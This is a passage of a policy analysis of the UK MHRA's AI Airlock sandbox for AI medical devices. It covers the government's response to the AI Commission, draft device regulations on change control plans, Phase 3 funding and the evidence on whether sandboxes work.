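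The MHRA has already proposed a similar approach for rare disease therapies, with a staged licence that it would grant on limited evidence and keep under continuous review. *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) noted that this would need a change in the law, and a staged route for AI devices may need one too. The paper also described a separate London sandbox in which up to ten makers of AI devices will use their products in live clinical settings under MHRA oversight.

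Staged authorisation would not bring a Class I product to patients any sooner. Its maker can already certify it and start selling, so a supervised stage would add a restriction.

### What the government accepted

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. Some of the commitments it announced are much firmer than others (MHRA, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026).

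| Subject | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Managing changes to AI devices | Issue draft guidance | By December 2026 |
| Qualification and classification | Consult | 2027 |
| All 44 recommendations | Publish a roadmap with timings and responsibilities | By spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | Explore new pathways | None given |

Only the first of these would give makers something they could apply, and even that will be a draft. It did not appear to have been published by 5 December 2026. "Accepting" staged authorisation means agreeing to look into it, so the government could still decide that it is too expensive or too risky.

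The announcement included no new budget for the recommendations, and the only funding it mentioned was the Airlock's existing three-year award. The MHRA's full 42-page *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out initial next steps for every recommendation. Stronger enforcement and continuous monitoring both require staff, so the roadmap will be more informative if it includes costs.

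Reactions from health bodies were favourable, but several had helped to write the plan. Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, welcomed the commitment to monitoring and to clear routes to redress. The Royal College of Radiologists said it was proud to have supported the work, and its president said that the current framework had gaps. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Matt Westmore, who also welcomed the response and wanted the arrangements for regulation and research to stay "clear, proportionate and connected".

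The sharper criticism concerned the draft regulations that the MHRA had published in May, before the Commission reported. Under the draft, according to a *Health Service Journal* article summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026), a company could self-certify a chatbot for treating severe mental illness "in the same category as a walking stick". The comparison is fair with regard to device class. The chatbot's maker would still have to analyse risks and report serious incidents, but no independent assessor would check its evidence before patients used it.

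Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, warned in *UK Medical Devices Reform* that the EU is changing its own device rules, so the UK and EU systems could diverge and add costs for European manufacturers.

### PCCPs in the draft 2026 regulations

The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would change the requirements that manufacturers in Great Britain must meet before they sell a device. The MHRA (2026) published the draft through the World Trade Organisation on 8 May so that other countries could comment. It also invited views from industry, Approved Bodies, healthcare providers and patients. A survey on the regulations' likely costs and benefits closed on 19 June.

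Latham & Watkins expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament. They still appeared to be in draft on 5 December. A separate route for devices already authorised in Australia, Canada or the United States would follow in 2028.

Under the draft, an Approved Body would have to approve each PCCP, which would become part of the product's technical documentation. The draft leaves out Class I devices and general in vitro diagnostics because their makers certify the products themselves, so there is no Approved Body to approve the plan and no outside recertification to avoid. Under current classifications, this exclusion covers all three products that Phase 2 tested on data: TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler.

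PANProfiler's position could change because the draft would reclassify in vitro diagnostics broadly along EU lines, and EU rules generally require an outside assessment of cancer tests. If PANProfiler moved into a class that needs an Approved Body, Panakeia would face more scrutiny but could use a PCCP.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft wrote that the draft left the provisions on software unchanged, presumably because the government was waiting for the Commission. That seems right about the risk class of most software, but it is too broad a description of the whole draft. Latham & Watkins and Hogan Lovells both describe the new PCCP provisions, and Hogan Lovells also lists explicit cybersecurity duties.

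The PCCP provisions in the draft regulations may not have come from the Airlock. Phase 2 examined PCCPs in detail and the MHRA recommended a legal basis for them, but the agency published that recommendation in June 2026, a month after the draft regulations. The idea is also older than the programme. The MHRA's *Chapter 10 Software as a medical device*, part of a 2022 response to a consultation, lists "predetermined change control" among the terms that respondents wanted the law to define.

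The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* sets out five guiding principles that the British, American and Canadian regulators agreed in 2023. The agency's *Implementation of the future regulations* says that consultation results from February and July 2025 informed the new pre-market rules. Airlock staff may have discussed their early findings with colleagues drafting the regulations, but the published record does not show this.

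The Airlock's work could still affect how PCCPs operate. The draft regulations create the mechanism, while guidance will have to explain which thresholds, tests and rollback arrangements are good enough. Safe Summarisation's plan is a detailed but flawed example.

Meanwhile, makers can use the five principles. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports the use of PCCPs, although they are not yet part of UK device law. Until they are, having a plan does not exempt a maker from any assessment that the current rules require.

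Parliament is also considering a larger change. In September 2026, amendments to the government's Health Bill aimed to support a future licensing regime for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026). Licensing could give the MHRA a direct role before devices are sold, which it lacks today, but the amendments appear only to prepare for it.

### What changes for a self-certified note-writing tool

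The draft regulations would not change the basic regulatory position of a tool like TORTUS. Latham & Watkins expect most software to stay in Class I in Great Britain. The maker would still self-certify the tool and could not use the new PCCP route.

Not having a PCCP does not delay this maker, because it can already update the tool without an Approved Body's permission. But patients lose an outside check on the updates. A tool that writes thousands of medical notes a day would not have its update plan reviewed, even though a Class IIa product with a narrow image-reading task would.

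The draft would tighten other duties. The maker would have to keep its technical file up to date, easy to search and available for the MHRA to inspect, and retain it for the device's lifetime plus ten years. For a product that changes several times a year, keeping the file current means recording which model and safeguards each version used. The tool would also need a unique identifier, which could help trace a faulty version if the identifier includes the version number.

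A ban on misleading or unsupported claims in advertising, labels and instructions could matter more. If a company registered its tool as administrative support but advertised that it "spots what doctors miss", the MHRA could challenge the claim directly. The ban would do less about scope drift, which companies don't advertise.

The 2027 consultation could have a larger effect than the regulations. If it leads the government to put note-writing tools in Class IIa, their makers would need Approved Body certificates and could then use PCCPs. A maker might adapt to the new regulations in June 2027 and face a different risk class soon afterwards. Approved Bodies would also have many more products to assess, and the MHRA had already asked in its survey whether their capacity might be a bottleneck.

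Reclassifying every such tool to get its updates checked would be expensive. The government could instead require makers of Class I devices to keep a written change plan and a log of test results, which the MHRA could inspect. That would provide less protection than approval in advance, but it would not add to the queue at Approved Bodies. Careful makers have reason to keep these records anyway, because they would need most of them if their product moved up a class.

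### Where each finding stands

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026. "Nothing yet" means the MHRA has recommended action but no guidance or draft rule has followed.

| Airlock finding | Status | Link to the Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Makers need to monitor AI devices after release | Law since June 2025, plus an accepted recommendation to monitor them throughout their lives | The law predates Phase 2; the MHRA says the Commission drew on Airlock learning in general |
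| PCCPs should set limits on changes and require evidence | Published guidance, as five international principles | None, because the principles predate the Airlock |
| PCCPs need a basis in UK law | Draft law, for devices that an Approved Body oversees | None shown |
| Updates to Class I devices and general in vitro diagnostics need clearer control | Nothing yet | Three Phase 2 products raised the problem |
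| The significance of a change depends on its effects | Accepted recommendation, with draft guidance on changes due by December 2026 | The MHRA recommended similar guidance after Phase 2, but no source credits the Airlock with the commitment |
| Rules on qualification need to address AI | Accepted recommendation, with a consultation due in 2027 | As above |
| Makers of AI diagnostics need guidance on accuracy measures | Nothing yet | Phase 2 recommendation |
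| Human review can weaken over time | Nothing yet | Phase 2 recommendation |
| Health products that are not devices need clear accountability | Nothing yet | Phase 2 recommendation |

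## Running the third phase on £1.2 million a year

Phase 3 is the first round of the AI Airlock to run on the three-year award. The MHRA opened applications on 6 October 2026, held a webinar for applicants on 22 October and planned to select the first participants in November. In early December it was still inviting applications on its programme page and had named no participants there. Selection may still be on schedule, because the agency said it would list participants once they had joined, and in Phase 2 it announced the candidates some weeks after choosing them. It may also be recruiting for later rounds, since it calls the current intake a "wave".

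| | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £1 million for one year | £1.2 million a year for three years |
| Problems | Intended purpose, accuracy of AI diagnostics, and monitoring and updates | Monitoring and regulation throughout a device's life |
| Who could apply | Organisations with the right to market their product in the UK | Device makers, academics and developers of related products, among others |
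| Recruitment | One three-week window | Waves, each with a theme |
| Tests on data | About five months | Longer, according to the MHRA |
| Main output | Case studies and 31 recommendations | Evidence and possible solutions for MHRA guidance and policy |

Developers should check the Phase 3 application documents for the closing date, selection criteria and length of testing, because the Phase 2 terms may no longer apply.

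### One theme for the first wave

The pilot assigned one product to each problem, and Phase 2 assigned two or three. The whole first wave of Phase 3 will work on post-market surveillance and the regulation of devices throughout their lives. With several products on one theme, the MHRA could ask every candidate to use the same measures, which would make their results easier to compare. For example, it could ask each to set a threshold for declining performance and record what happened when the product crossed it, a step that the pilot's monitoring project, FAMOS, never reached.

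Phase 2 left other questions that fit this theme. NHS England used an LLM judge that nobody had calibrated against clinicians, and Eye2Gene had no confirmed diagnosis for many of its patients. The first wave does not cover the other two Phase 2 problems, intended purpose and the accuracy of AI diagnostics. Unless a later wave returns to them, the MHRA will have to write any guidance on accuracy measures using the evidence it already has.

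The MHRA has promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026, before the first wave can produce results. Phase 3 can therefore influence the final version or a later revision, but not the draft.

### Why monitoring needs longer tests

The case for longer tests is particularly strong for monitoring, because a decline in performance can take months to measure. Suppose the maker of a tool that writes discharge summaries wants to know whether serious omissions have risen from 2 to 4 per cent of summaries. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, clinicians would need to check about 1,140 summaries from before the change and the same number from after it. At 50 a week, this would take 46 weeks, and a five-month test would give them barely enough time to check the first set.

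A year-long test is also more likely to include a real update. NHS England chose when to replace its LLM and tested the new one on synthetic notes. In a longer test, a supplier might withdraw or replace a model on its own schedule, and the candidate would have to respond while people were using the product. The MHRA could find out whether clinicians check AI-written notes less carefully after six months than in their first week, which neither earlier round measured.

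Extra time will not help much if the data are synthetic. Synthetic notes contain only the changes someone put into them, so a year of testing on them would reveal little about changes that hospitals fail to anticipate.

If planning takes about three months, as in Phase 2, the three years of funding have room for two consecutive waves of twelve-month tests. Candidates selected in November 2026 could start testing in February 2027 and finish in February 2028. The MHRA would need to select a second group by about October 2027 for it to test for a year and report before the funding ends in March 2029. The MHRA could fit in more tests by overlapping the waves, but its staff would then have to support both groups at once.

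### Applicants with a solution instead of a product

The MHRA now invites academics, developers of "related, innovative solutions" and others to apply with proposals for solving the regulatory problems. A statistician could apply with a method for estimating accuracy when few diagnoses are confirmed. A software company could offer a tool that detects when a supplier has changed its LLM.

This is a smaller change than it sounds. The pilot included FAMOS, a service for monitoring other companies' AI, and UCL took part in Phase 2 with its own software. A research group without a product could also take part by joining a lead applicant, because the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot call for applications* allowed lead applicants to work with other organisations. The main difference in Phase 3 is that such a group can apply in its own right.

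Wider entry could help with the weakest part of the earlier tests: companies judged their own products with measures they had designed. A university could test several makers' products with one method. But companies that sell monitoring tools would gain customers if the MHRA's guidance required the kind of monitoring they offer. The MHRA could reduce this conflict of interest by testing each tool on another company's product and having someone else check the results.

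If Phase 3 candidates again have to fund their own studies, academics may also struggle with the cost. A company can hope to recover it through sales, but a university group will usually need a grant. Longer tests raise the cost for everyone. In the discharge summary example, checking 2,280 summaries at ten minutes each would take one clinician 380 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work.

A small firm that can spare staff for five months may not be able to spare them for twelve, and a longer test increases the risk that it will run out of money before the end. The pilot lost one of its five candidates to insolvency in a much shorter period. The MHRA could ask for evidence of funding before it accepts a company for a year-long test, but that would favour larger firms.

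### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE launched a second sandbox, for AI products that support mental health. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes it as an expansion of the AI Airlock. The new sandbox uses the same method but has its own application process. Applications close at 2pm on 22 January 2027, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026), and shortlisted candidates will go through a further assessment.

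Applicants have about eight and a half weeks to apply, compared with three in Phase 2 and two in the pilot. This increase is a better test of whether more time attracts large companies and universities than the one week added in Phase 2, although the window includes Christmas and the subject is different.

The sandbox covers AI-enabled digital mental health technologies, from software that provides therapeutic support to virtual reality therapy that incorporates AI. AI chatbots are the most familiar example, and the MHRA cited research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults had used one for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Device law covers only chatbots that have a medical purpose.

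That boundary is at least as hard to draw here as it was for Numan's weight-management coach. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise after a stressful day looks like a wellbeing product, but one that offers the same exercise as part of treatment for panic disorder has a medical purpose. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* page lists guidance on whether such a product is a device and which class it belongs in, so candidates have more guidance to start with than the pilot's candidates did.

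#### Evidence for the regulator and for NICE

The MHRA considers whether a device is safe and does what its maker claims. NICE's involvement adds the question of whether the device helps patients enough to justify its cost to the NHS. The main Airlock does not focus on this question. A safe chatbot could still fail NICE's assessment if it works no better than a cheaper alternative.

NICE is taking part through its HTA Lab, where it develops new methods of evaluation without affecting its live assessments. The sandbox will examine what evidence each organisation needs and how to manage AI's risks. If a single study could satisfy both, developers would save time and money. As in the main Airlock, taking part does not exempt a product from device law or guarantee that the NHS will adopt it.

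It is hard to show that a mental health product works because many people improve without it. If 40 per cent of a chatbot's users feel better after eight weeks, but so do 35 per cent of similar people on a waiting list, the chatbot may account for only 5 percentage points. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute the full 40 per cent to the chatbot. The MHRA has sponsored a BSI standard on designing clinical studies for these products, which covers comparison groups, safety and effectiveness measures, and length of follow-up. BSI plans to publish it in early 2027, in time for the sandbox's candidates to use it.

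Chatbots are also a poor fit for the "shadow" testing that TORTUS used. A second version of a note-writing tool can process the same consultation in the background because its notes do not affect what the patient and doctor say. But a chatbot's reply changes what the user writes next, so testers could see a shadow version's alternative reply to one message but not how the user would have responded to it. That matters most for failures that build up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually starting to agree with a user's delusions.

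Candidates could use simulated users, played by people or by another LLM, to test how their devices respond to a suicidal crisis without putting a patient at risk. They would then need to show that the simulated users behave like real ones. The sandbox's network of clinicians and people with experience of mental health conditions could help judge this.

Another difficulty with monitoring after release is that many people do not realise they can report problems with these tools through the Yellow Card scheme, according to research by Woodnewton cited by the MHRA. The agency has since made this clearer on the scheme's website. Until more users know they can report problems, a low number of reports is weak evidence that a product is safe.

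#### Wellcome's £2 million

The money for this sandbox is separate from the £3.6 million. In November 2025 Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research, gave the MHRA and NICE £2 million for their work on digital mental health until autumn 2028. One of the four tasks in the MHRA's announcement was to set up an AI airlock. The others were to explore whether countries could rely on each other's regulatory decisions, to improve the evidence behind products on the UK market, and to examine whether evidence from one country applies in another.

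The MHRA and NICE therefore cannot spend the whole £2 million on the sandbox. If they divided it equally among the four tasks, the sandbox would get £500,000, though they have not announced such a split. Staff from the main Airlock may also spend some time on the sandbox, since the MHRA describes its multi-year funding as a framework for exploring specialist areas alongside the main waves.

The London sandbox that Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou described is separate from the Airlock, although the MHRA oversees both. Clinicians there will use the products in live care, so the results could show whether clinicians catch a product's mistakes, which the Airlock's tests cannot show.

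### How many products the award can support

At Phase 2's rate of seven products a year, £1.2 million comes to about £171,000 per product. The candidates would not receive this money. If they continue to pay for their own studies, most of it will presumably go on the MHRA's staff, workshops, outside experts and reports.

The illustration below shows how the figure changes with longer tests or more products. It assumes that 30 per cent of the award goes on shared costs such as recruitment, governance and publishing. The MHRA has not published a breakdown, so the real share could be quite different.

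| Scenario | Products in three years | Award per product | After shared costs | Per month of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven products a year, five-month tests | 21 | £171,000 | £120,000 | £24,000 |
| Ten products a year, five-month tests | 30 | £120,000 | £84,000 | £17,000 |
| Two waves of seven, twelve-month tests | 14 | £257,000 | £180,000 | £15,000 |
| Two waves of four, twelve-month tests | 8 | £450,000 | £315,000 | £26,000 |

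Two waves of seven would give each product more money in total than in the first scenario, but over a third less for each month of testing. To keep monthly support about the same, the MHRA could take only four products in each wave. It would then test eight in three years, one more than Phase 2 admitted in a single year. If 51 applied again, fewer than one in twelve would get a place in a wave of four.

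The monthly figures probably overstate the cost of longer tests, because the team writes one test plan and one final report per product, however long the test lasts. A monitoring study may also have months when the software collects data and the regulator has little to do. The MHRA might be able to manage seven products if it concentrated staff time on the start and end of each test and any warnings in between.

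Workshops are another way to include more products. Only three of the seven Phase 2 candidates were tested on data. If each of the four workshop-only candidates took a quarter as much of the team's effort as each of those three, an annual budget of £1.2 million would come to £300,000 for each product tested on data and £75,000 for each of the others. The average of £171,000 describes neither group well. A wave with three long tests and several workshop candidates would cost much less than one with seven long tests, but it would produce less evidence about monitoring, which workshops cannot measure.

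Wellcome's grant, spread over about two and a half years, is worth roughly £800,000 a year for a single field of medicine, or two thirds of the main Airlock's annual budget. The grant also pays for more than a sandbox, but the comparison suggests that £1.2 million a year is modest for AI devices across the whole of healthcare.

### What three years make possible

The MHRA announced the Phase 2 funding on 23 June 2025, the day it opened applications, when little more than nine months of the financial year remained. It knew its Phase 3 budget six months before inviting applications. It can offer staff longer contracts and keep people who have learned how to run these tests. It can also change the second wave in response to problems in the first.

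Several changes in the rules should take effect while the programme is running.

| When | What happens | What the Airlock could examine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | First safety reports fall due for Class IIa devices that went on sale when the surveillance rules took effect | Whether the reports reveal a gradual decline in performance |
| June 2027, if Parliament agrees | PCCPs become part of UK device law | How Approved Bodies judge the first plans |
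| During 2027 | The MHRA consults on qualification and classification | How proposed definitions apply to real products |
| June 2028 | First surveillance reports fall due for Class I devices that went on sale when the rules took effect | What makers monitor when no Approved Body reviews their work |

The Class I reports may be the most useful, because manufacturers have to submit them only if the MHRA asks. Airlock candidates could agree to share theirs, and the MHRA could compare what each manufacturer chose to measure. The one-year rounds were too short to follow a product from its surveillance plan to its first report.

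### Funding after March 2029

The award covers nothing after March 2029, so a late start to the second wave would leave its tests unfinished. Phase 2 overran into April and May 2026, when the new funding had already begun. An overrun in 2029 would have no new funding to draw on unless the government had renewed the programme by then.

Guidance will also need updating after the funding ends. If the MHRA publishes thresholds for monitoring note-writing tools in 2028, newer products may make them outdated within a year or two. Someone would have to revise them, ideally using new tests.

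In Phase 3, the MHRA aims to develop a sustainable long-term model for the sandbox, produce practical guidance and tie outputs to its policy priorities. Another DHSC grant would be the simplest way to continue, but the programme would face the same uncertainty when that grant ended.

Charging candidates would raise little unless the fees were high. A fee of £10,000 from each of seven candidates would bring in £70,000, about 6 per cent of the annual budget. Covering the full budget would take about £171,000 from each candidate, which few small firms could afford on top of their own studies. Fees that high would also make the regulator dependent on companies whose products it may later have to act against.

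Charities could pay for sandboxes in particular fields, as Wellcome has done, but they would choose the fields that matter to them. Wellcome's current grant also ends in autumn 2028, a few months before the DHSC's. The MHRA could instead pay for a small permanent team from its general budget and seek outside money only for large tests. This would be the most secure way to maintain guidance, though the team would have to compete with the agency's other work for funds.

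## Judging whether the Airlock works

The pilot had four objectives: to investigate regulatory problems using real products, recommend changes to the rules, evaluate the programme and secure funding for later years. It succeeded by that standard. According to the MHRA's pilot report, it completed work on four products, produced 40 recommendations and had an outside evaluation, and the government later funded Phase 2. But meeting these objectives does not show that any rules improved or that patients benefited.

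The agency's public statements are more ambitious. On its programme page, the MHRA promises better guidance and quicker solutions to regulatory problems. When it announced the £3.6 million, its director of innovation and compliance, James Pound, said the programme had shown how testing could help bring safe technologies "to patients faster". Together these statements suggest four aims, and each needs its own evidence.

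| Aim | What would count as success | Published evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules | Different Approved Bodies give the same answer about the same product | 71 recommendations from two rounds, but no guidance credited to them |
| Faster access | Patients get useful AI devices sooner than they otherwise would | None |
| Safer products | Fewer harmful errors once clinicians use the product | Tests of safeguards, all outside patient care |
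| A better-informed regulator | MHRA staff settle questions about AI faster and more consistently | Accounts from participants and staff |

These aims can conflict. If new guidance moved note-writing tools into a higher risk class, the rules would be clearer and the products might be safer, but new tools would take longer to reach hospitals. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of the programme's success.

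An earlier MHRA proposal with a similar name would have affected the speed of access more directly. *AI in imaging* describes an "airlock process" that would have let makers sell some software with limited evidence while the regulator monitored it for a fixed period. The present Airlock does not allow such early sales, so it can speed up access only indirectly, by preparing developers better or making the rules easier to follow.

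### Woodnewton's evaluation of Phase 2

The MHRA appointed the research agency Woodnewton to evaluate Phase 2. Woodnewton interviewed participants, observed some activities and surveyed a wider group with rating scales and open questions. It looked at whether the programme was meeting its objectives, had learned from the pilot and could grow.

The MHRA's Phase 2 programme report described "consistently strong satisfaction" with how the team ran the programme, communicated and involved people. It didn't give the ratings or the number of interviews and survey responses.

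Participants praised the programme's management and the trust it created between companies and the regulator. Woodnewton also found signs that MHRA staff had learned from the work. Most participants valued the workshops, but some found them too theoretical or unevenly run, and thought that those who knew the most about regulation dominated the discussion. This is a weakness because four of the seven products were tested only in workshops. Evidence from a nurse who knows how people use a product on a night shift is harder to replace than evidence from a company's regulatory adviser, even if she has less to say about the Medical Devices Regulations.

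The timetable caused more trouble. Participants had about six months for several strands of work at once, but the programme's technical experts thought that testing alone needed 6 to 12 months. Participants also wanted less paperwork, more productive meetings, simpler terminology and a clearer idea at the start of how much staff time they would need. They asked for more AI specialists within the programme, more senior backing, more patients and clinicians, and more contact with the other candidates.

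Their most consistent concern was the Airlock's final output. They had gained clarity about their own products but wanted guidance that applied to everyone. They told Woodnewton that the Airlock's long-term credibility would depend on "demonstrable regulatory impact".

### Complaints that returned from the pilot

Professor Carl Macrae led the University of Nottingham's evaluation of the pilot. The MHRA published more about this evaluation's methods than about Woodnewton's. The evaluators held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, including two from each candidate organisation at two points in the programme. They also observed meetings, read documents and ran three focus groups with the Airlock team.

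The evaluators gave the Airlock team feedback throughout the pilot, which helped the team make improvements but also meant the evaluators were assessing a programme they had influenced. The MHRA's acknowledgements list the University of Nottingham among the organisations represented in the pilot's governance groups. It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether the evaluators were the university's representatives.

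Most of the pilot's complaints came up again in Phase 2.

| Complaint or request in the pilot | What happened in Phase 2 |
|---|---|
| The short timetable limited the depth of testing | Returned |
| Candidates needed clearer guidance when they joined | Returned, with added complaints about terminology |
| Candidates wanted closer contact with the experts | Returned as a request to use expertise better |
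| Some people at workshops did not contribute | Returned in another form, with regulatory specialists dominating some sessions |
| Participants wanted practical, public guidance | Returned as the most consistent concern |
| Some participants wanted a clearer common focus | Largely resolved, because the MHRA grouped the products by problem |

The repeated complaint about time stems partly from one-year funding, so Phase 3 has a good chance of resolving it. The complaints about onboarding and terminology are harder to excuse. A glossary and an honest estimate of the hours involved would take very little to produce, and the MHRA had heard about the onboarding problem before Phase 2 began.

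The demand for guidance is different because the Airlock team cannot meet it by running the programme better. Other parts of the MHRA have to write the guidance, and some changes need ministers and Parliament to act. The Datasphere Initiative, which studies and promotes sandboxes, also listed applying lessons to everyday regulation as one of the programme's challenges.

### What satisfaction surveys cannot show

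Participants are good judges of whether a workshop was well run, but they are much less able to judge whether the Airlock made their product safer or brought it to market sooner, because they cannot know what would have happened without it.

The MHRA picked seven developers from 51 applicants, partly because they were ready to start. If they later do well, it may be because they were already stronger companies rather than because the Airlock helped them. They also received free advice from a regulator whose goodwill they may need again, which gives them some reason to rate the programme favourably, even in an anonymous survey.

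A comparison group would help show whether the Airlock works. For the pilot, the MHRA interviewed nine applicants and accepted five. The four it rejected were probably more like those five than the applicants it didn't interview were. The agency could have asked all nine a year later whether they had settled their product's class, raised money or started selling the product. It could do the same with the shortlist for Phase 3.

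Only eleven products have completed the Airlock so far, too few for a firm answer on whether it works. Suppose half of comparable products gained a certificate within two years, and taking part in the Airlock raised that to 70 per cent. A study comparing participating and non-participating products would need about 93 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

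The candidates' own experiments also do not show whether the Airlock made a difference, because they examined the products' behaviour.

The MHRA has published no figures on time to market or patient outcomes for either round. Its programme page lists the developers that took part but not what happened to their products afterwards. Neither that page nor the two programme reports mention that any of the eleven products has since moved to a different risk class, gained a new approval or left the market. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since the MHRA didn't set up a public record of such events.

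The Airlock can admit only a few products, so it could do the most good by improving rules that affect every manufacturer. Its influence on those rules is also easier to document. For each new piece of guidance, the MHRA could publish the passage that changed, the Airlock finding that led to the change and any other evidence it used.

### Objections to sandboxes

Many of the best-known criticisms of sandboxes concern finance. Allen (2019), a US law professor, argued in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that relaxing rules for financial firms can put consumers at risk. The Airlock suspends no rules and keeps its tests away from patient care, so this objection to it is weak, but four others apply more directly.

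A regulator that spends months solving problems with a company may start to see those problems from the company's side. The pilot's evaluators recognised this tension between staying independent and giving helpful guidance. The MHRA's best reply is that regulators have to talk to companies anyway, and that the Airlock includes outside experts in those talks and publishes reports afterwards. The Airlock also doesn't decide whether a candidate's product can go on sale.

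That reply is more convincing for decisions about single products than for the rules. If guidance made TORTUS's advice on safeguards an expectation, for example, TORTUS would already comply while its competitors had to catch up. The MHRA should therefore test proposed guidance on companies that did not help produce the evidence.

Knight and Mitchell (2020), two US legal scholars, warned in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes can privilege participants over their competitors. The MHRA told pilot applicants that taking part would "derisk" their products and might benefit future routes to market. iatroX, which offers an AI tool for clinicians, wrote that public reports from a sandbox would raise buyers' confidence.

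Makers admitted to the Airlock have an advantage for now. After Phase 2, they understood their own products better, while other makers had reports with no formal status. The usual defence is that everyone gains from what the regulator learns. The World Bank noted that innovators outside a health sandbox may benefit from new guidance, but they can benefit only once it is published. Publishing guidance quickly would reduce the advantage more than changing the admission process would.

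A handful of products cannot represent the whole market. One product can be enough to reveal an ambiguous rule, but it takes far more evidence to show how common a problem is or where to set a safety threshold.

The European Society of Radiology made a related objection to the EU's sandboxes in *Guiding AI in radiology*. It argued that national sandboxes will not be enough because efficient testing needs data from several countries, with a wide range of equipment and patients. It also warned that large tests under limited regulation could put patients' safety and privacy at risk. The first point applies to the UK as well, particularly for rare diseases.

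**Use of scarce staff.** People who understand both AI and device law are hard to find, and those who run a sandbox have less time to write guidance or investigate unsafe products. The demands on them are growing, because besides the main Airlock, the MHRA is running the mental health sandbox and is due to oversee the one in London. Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026) reports that the agency is also collecting evidence for another sandbox, on AI in medicines safety.

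The reply is that the work trains staff and may save time later, if one piece of guidance replaces hundreds of separate enquiries. Woodnewton found that MHRA staff learned from Phase 2, which supports the claim about training, but nobody has measured whether the work saves time.

A sandbox may also be the wrong tool for some questions. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, treats sandboxes as one of several regulatory tools and considers when others are more appropriate. One example is the question of whether summarising a consultation is a medical purpose. More tests might show how often summaries contain errors, but somebody still has to interpret the law, which the MHRA could do by publishing a draft for comment. A sandbox is more useful for questions that discussion alone cannot answer, such as which monitoring signals detect a failing product.

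### Who supports the programme

The Airlock has plenty of public support, though much of it comes from people involved in the programme. Dom Pimenta, TORTUS's chief executive, said in the MHRA's announcement that the extended programme could set "a global benchmark" for deploying clinical AI. The Health Research Authority, which advises the programme, welcomed Phase 3. HTN reported that the National Commission, which the MHRA launched, recommended extending the use of sandboxes to develop and test safe ways of deploying AI.

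These people know the programme well, so their support is better evidence than an endorsement from someone who hasn't taken part. But it would be more persuasive alongside the views of rejected applicants, patients and the hospitals that buy the products. Woodnewton's remit included patients' views on AI in healthcare, but the MHRA's summary does not report those views, though it does record a recommendation to involve patients and the public more.

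### Results from other sandboxes

The best outcome data come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose sandbox opened in 2016. In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA reported that about 90 per cent of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. This figure has the same problem as the Airlock's satisfaction results, because the FCA chose promising firms and many would probably have launched anyway.

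Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem more carefully in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*. They compared firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with similar firms that did not, and firms in earlier groups with those in later ones. The second comparison is more useful because the FCA had selected both sets of firms, so differences in quality should matter less. After entering, firms raised 15 per cent more capital and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. They thought the sandbox had reduced both investors' uncertainty about the firms and the costs of dealing with regulation.

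Some of this could carry over to medicine. Most Airlock applicants are small firms, and an investor may be more willing to back one that has discussed its legal status with the regulator. But unlike the FCA, the Airlock does not let firms test products on real customers, so its effect on investment could be smaller.

Increased investment is also a poor measure of whether a healthcare sandbox works. Attracting money and customers is a meaningful test for a payment app, but a diagnostic tool can do both and still miss cancers. The FCA study provides good evidence that a sandbox can help companies, but very little evidence about whether one can protect patients.

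Health sandboxes are more similar to the Airlock, but the evidence on them mostly describes what they produced. A presentation published by Development Asia (2026) compared three of these sandboxes.

| Sandbox | Period | Scope | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Licensing Experimentation and Adaptation Programme | 2018–2021 | Narrow: telemedicine and mobile medicine | Informed a new healthcare services law |
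| Care Quality Commission, England | 2019–2020 | Broad: digital triage, AI diagnostics and digital assistants | Inspection frameworks and informal guidance |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | 2018 onwards | Broad: personal data in many industries | Guidance for firms on data protection law |

Of the three sandboxes, the one with the narrowest scope influenced legislation. This fits the MHRA's decision to give the first wave of Phase 3 a single theme, but three cases cannot show that a narrow scope was the reason. The organisations running the sandboxes also had different legal powers. Singapore's health ministry was responsible for the law, whereas the Care Quality Commission cannot change legislation. The MHRA falls between the two because it can draft regulations but not enact them.

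### The EU's sandboxes and the US approach to updates

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes. Each state originally had to have at least one by August 2026, according to FARI, an AI institute in Brussels. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so developers should check the current deadline and whether their national sandbox is open.

A company gets more from an EU sandbox than from the Airlock. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the EU's AI Act during the test, although the company remains liable for any harm. It can also ask for a report at the end. The bodies that assess its product are legally required to take that report into account favourably, which is not true of an Airlock report.

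Despite these benefits, 27 countries may interpret the same law differently, and companies may look for the most lenient sandbox. A separate proposal would also create sandboxes under the EU's medical device rules, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that the proposal does not explain how these would work with those under the AI Act. The paper also cautions that sandboxes are temporary and project-specific, and cannot authorise new technologies on a large scale.

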